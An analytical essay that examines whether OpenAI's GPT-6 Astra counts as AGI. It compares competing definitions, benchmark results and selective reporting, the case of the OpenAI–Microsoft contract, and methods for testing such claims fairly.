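The best-known AGI claims of September 2026 came without a profile, a checklist or any other stated test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the press briefing its president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra met their own standard.

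Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA made the chips that trained Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Much of the rest of the post was about those chips and 400,000 more on the way, according to 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports.

The AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. Anyone judging their claims must therefore ask which definition applies, which system the claim is about, what the evidence is, under what conditions it was obtained, what is missing and who decides.

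### Brockman's reasons

Brockman's main reason was computer use. A model that works through the screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle operate any software a person can, so nobody has to write a separate connector for each program. He told reporters that Astra does this "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 75 minutes, but a claim of superhuman speed requires a comparison with people, and Astra's score is still well short of 100%.

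Brockman gave further reasons in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written guides that show its models how to do things at the company, and that some of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better methods by itself. One would expect this from a more general system, though Brockman gave no figures. He also thinks a system can count as learning if it writes notes and uses them later, and he considers where the memory is stored a detail.

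Brockman once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI. He now calls the concept "blurry" and says that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross most people's threshold. He may well prove right, but a claim spread over three models is hard to test, because its defenders can always dismiss one model's bad result by saying that a different model crossed the threshold.

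### Which definition

OpenAI has defined AGI in at least two ways. Its charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and another definition refers to systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the first definition rests on a value judgement about which work counts. The second does not specify which humans, what they are doing or what tools they have. Aguilera Briones calls such gaps hidden parameters and argues that they largely determine the verdict.

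In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. His definition, R&D World reports, was an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, even if the company was only a viral app that soon "kind of dies away". Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at 0%. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post did not mention this standard.

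The same model gets different verdicts under different definitions:

| Definition of AGI | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown; about 21% on paid freelance projects |
| Learns as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Fewer moves than the human baseline in new games, but at far greater cost |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains (*A Definition of AGI*) | No published score |
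| Creates a billion-dollar company (Huang, March 2026) | No example when Huang made the September claim |
| Forrester's criteria of August 2025 | Just reaches the first of four stages, according to Forrester |

Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, concludes that AGI is here but "barely competent". To its credit, it published its criteria a year before the result. It defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. Astra built tools when it wrote its own Python libraries during unfamiliar games. It also learned during those games but lost what it had learned at the end of each run. Forrester considers collaboration the weakest of the three.

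Much of this evidence comes from one set of games. The first stage also requires less than the definition, since a system only has to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", while the definition requires autonomy across domains. "Barely competent" may therefore be a fair description of Astra even if it is not an AGI.

The most developed case that AGI has arrived appeared before Astra. In a 2026 comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that the models of the time already qualified. They consider broad competence enough, since no person is perfect or able to do everything, and a machine should not have to be either. If they are right, AGI arrived before Brockman and Huang said it had, and Astra is a better AGI than the earlier ones.

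In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies to this kind of argument by saying that strong benchmark results don't establish general intelligence, even though general intelligence would produce them. He says AI still lacks flexibility, generality and reliability. Part of his evidence is that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. This is a poor measure of ability, because a firm can also fail to make good use of a capable employee.

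The two sides disagree mainly about what a gap in ability means. A lawyer who speaks no French has a predictable gap but can still be generally intelligent. Occasionally forgetting which client is which is a different kind of problem, because the lapses are unpredictable. Chen and colleagues' argument works well for predictable gaps, but Marcus's complaint about reliability is stronger if a model's failures are scattered among tasks it usually does well. A tester can find out which kind of failure a model has by repeating ordinary tasks many times with small changes.

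Johnson declines to give a verdict on the usual terms, saying that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived doesn't prove that it hasn't, although 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) treats it as proof, arguing that a real arrival would end the debate. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to concepts such as "art" and "democracy", which both describe and praise a thing, and about which competent people keep disagreeing whatever the evidence. People could therefore argue about the label for decades after a machine could do everything they do.

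### Whether the goalposts moved

Forrester accuses independent critics of shifting the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. The charge has some historical basis. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary after each advance, from chess to chatbots, to exclude machines. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived. They based this on language models doing things that nobody had directly trained them to do, so from their point of view every later requirement is an extra one.

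Critics reply that the old tests did not measure what people had hoped. The clearest case is chess, because Deep Blue won at chess and could do nothing else. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did so well on the first ARC-AGI test that some people asked whether it was AGI. François Chollet, who created the test, said it was not, because o3 still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks (Fortune, 2024).

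The objection that a passed test was a bad test is sound only if it can be wrong. If critics raise it after every pass, no machine could ever qualify. Critics can avoid this by saying beforehand that a pass won't be enough. ARC Prize did so when it launched its games in March, so its refusal to call Astra AGI in September was consistent with its earlier position. Critics can also point to a specific ordinary task that the successful system fails, as Chollet did with o3.

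Forrester's main example is Marcus, who made a bet with Miles Brundage about ten tasks in December 2024 and helped write *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. Forrester reverses the order, saying that Marcus shifted from the definition to the ten tasks. Marcus has still backed two different standards, one of which includes prize-calibre books and screenplays, and it would be fair to ask which one a system has to meet.

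Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. Huang's test included a billion-dollar company in March but no longer did by September. According to a press report quoted by Siegler, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. The charter's wording about economically valuable work is much harder to satisfy than Brockman's description.

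### Which system

Within days of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The solution was still open to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The AGI Society argues that when several systems show different abilities, no one system necessarily has them all. Astra gets credit for the difficult work of formalization, but not for the discovery. If OpenAI wanted to claim AGI for the internal model, it would have to do so explicitly and let people test that model on everything else.

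Critics can also judge a model by evidence about its predecessors. Roytburg quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who rejects the AGI claim and describes asking GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is Astra's predecessor, so its need for supervision doesn't count against Astra. 虎嗅网 describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave too freely and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Most of those months came before Astra's release, so the shop's problems are also mainly evidence about older models.

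Even the name "Astra" covers more than one system. According to Forlini, OpenAI gave its strongest cybersecurity abilities only to selected partners, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. Most users therefore probably can't get the abilities behind Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra and later released GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 passed a test in November, that would not show that the September claim about GPT-6 was true.

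### Which evidence, and under what conditions

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed, including Turing's game, the coffee test, and the Marcus and Brundage tasks. There were three kinds of evidence.

Besides ARC-AGI-3, Astra was tested directly on other recent benchmarks, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the percentages can't be ranked against one another, but they show that a claimant could make Astra look nearly perfect or rather weak by choosing which scores to quote.

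For two of the older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could point only to earlier GPT models. Evidence from those models is a reasonable basis for a guess about Astra, but GPT-4.5's success in Turing's game depended heavily on being told to play a character, and a later model with different training might not play it as well. The Lovelace Test requires a system to produce something that its designers cannot account for through its design. Developers of large neural networks can't trace most outputs back to the design, so on a loose reading even a dull poem might pass.

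The third group has no results. The society says Astra has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence, so the question remains open for each of them.

Even in the direct results, several Claude models did better than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and on Artificial Analysis' overall index, according to TechSpot. If benchmark scores make Astra an AGI, a similar case can be made for some of its competitors, and Brockman would need another reason to single out Astra.

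Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by someone who profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. A claimant who picks the benchmark has the same advantage. The danger can be put in numbers. Suppose there are 20 respected benchmarks, and a system that is not general has a 20% chance of beating people on each, independently of the others. The chance that it beats them on at least one is:

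1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

Claimants can almost always find a success to announce if they choose the benchmark after testing, but they have a 20% chance of succeeding by luck if they name it beforehand.

The conditions of a test can mislead as much as the choice of test. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness and settings. TechRepublic compared the higher figure with the average human tester's 48%, although that average comes from the easier public games. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers warned that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization. If so, a customer who types an ordinary request may get worse results.

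It also matters who has tested the model. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had been allowed to try Astra before its release but sceptics had not. People who expect a model to succeed tend to give it tasks that show what it can do. A developer who wants a credible verdict should give sceptics early access.

### What is missing, and how to look for it

OpenAI's launch materials did not include a score on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. A missing score is some evidence of a poor result, though not proof. Suppose a developer would publish 80% of good scores and 40% of poor ones. It would then withhold 20% of good scores and 60% of poor ones, so a missing score would divide the odds of a good result by three. A judge who initially gave a good result a 50% chance would lower that to 25%. The real publication rates are unknown, and OpenAI may have moved on to newer tests, in which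 case the omission would mean very little.

The other large gap is learning that lasts. Brockman's view that notes can count as memory is reasonable, since people also rely on notebooks, but such memory should be tested over a period longer than a game. 虎嗅网 points out that Astra's shorthand from the ARC games was discarded after use and did not build up from one task to the next. A tester could train Astra in an office job on Monday, correct its mistakes during the week, and see whether it repeats them on Friday.

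Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicts that such gaps are easy to find, and promised in Information Age to eat a hat if nobody could find simple tasks that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Walsh also doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist, because of the word "general" in the term.

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI as a book title and later co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test similar to Walsh's search. He uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A team would look for ordinary cognitive tasks that the system fails, and the system would pass if a determined search found none. This suits a claim of general ability better than a fixed list of tasks does, because the developer cannot prepare for tasks that the team has not yet thought of.

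The result depends on how many tasks the team tries and how it chooses them. If a system fails one ordinary task in 500, a team that tries 100 at random has about an 18% chance of finding a failure, and a team that tries 1,000 has about an 86% chance. A skilled team would do better by concentrating on likely weaknesses. The developer should therefore not choose the team or decide when it stops.

A test that allows no failures would rule out everybody, since an adult who has a 95% chance of doing each of 1,000 ordinary tasks will fail about 50 of them. A fair test would count only tasks that nearly every adult can do on repeated attempts, and would run the same search for failures on a few people as a control.

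Astra would probably have failed this test in September, since it scored about 40 points below people on everyday questions about pictures and short videos. Those questions were aimed at adults, so Walsh could still be proved wrong. People ordinarily use their minds as well as their eyes to notice why someone has stopped running after a bus, so the gap is relevant to a claim of AGI even if a defender of Astra could call it a weakness of eyesight.

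### Who decides, and what depends on it

For six months, two companies had an official procedure for deciding whether AGI had arrived. Under an agreement of October 28, 2025, as 虎嗅网 describes it, OpenAI could propose that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to confirm it. The panel's decision would have affected money and technology:

| | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
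|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, whatever the technical progress |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel confirms AGI or 2030, whichever is earlier | No longer dependent on a declaration of AGI |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |

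OpenAI would have gained from an early ruling that AGI had arrived and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to ask outsiders to judge. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether it had arrived had not changed. On April 27 they replaced the terms that depended on AGI with fixed dates, so applying the contract no longer requires deciding whether AGI has arrived.

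When Brockman spoke in September, announcing AGI no longer triggered anything in the agreement, so nobody had to examine the claim. This also removes the suspicion that OpenAI declared AGI to escape its payments, since the declaration could not have that effect.

OpenAI and Huang still have other financial interests in the claim that AGI has arrived. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and Huang's company sells AI chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before the launch and saw no significance in declaring it. Walsh agreed about the term but thought declaring AGI mattered to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. The people who dispute the claim have smaller interests. Marcus has a bet on the question, and Forrester's article invites clients to schedule a guidance session.

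Investors are sometimes treated as impartial judges of AGI claims, though market prices reflect what they expect AI to do to the economy. A machine could match a typical adult at every mental task and still be too expensive, or too tightly regulated, to change growth much. On the first trading day after Huang's post, NVIDIA's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin thinks share prices reflect too many things at once and prefers to watch real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates, so a general expectation of explosive growth would raise them noticeably. Astra had little effect on these rates.

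Under Aguilera Briones' framework, the 2025 agreement did well on certification because outsiders had to confirm the claim. It did badly on revision because the two companies could, and did, rewrite the rule between themselves. The framework is still untested, since Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and scored them alone, and other people might score them differently.

This section is mainly for governments and other bodies that have to use somebody else's definition. Suppose a country requires a licence for any AGI that controls part of its electricity grid, and copies its definition of AGI from a developer. The developer could tell the regulator that its model falls just short of AGI while telling investors that AGI has nearly arrived. Aguilera Briones argues that a country needs to be able to contest, certify and revise such a threshold itself. For the grid, it might be simpler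 to leave AGI out of the law and list what a system must be able to do safely.
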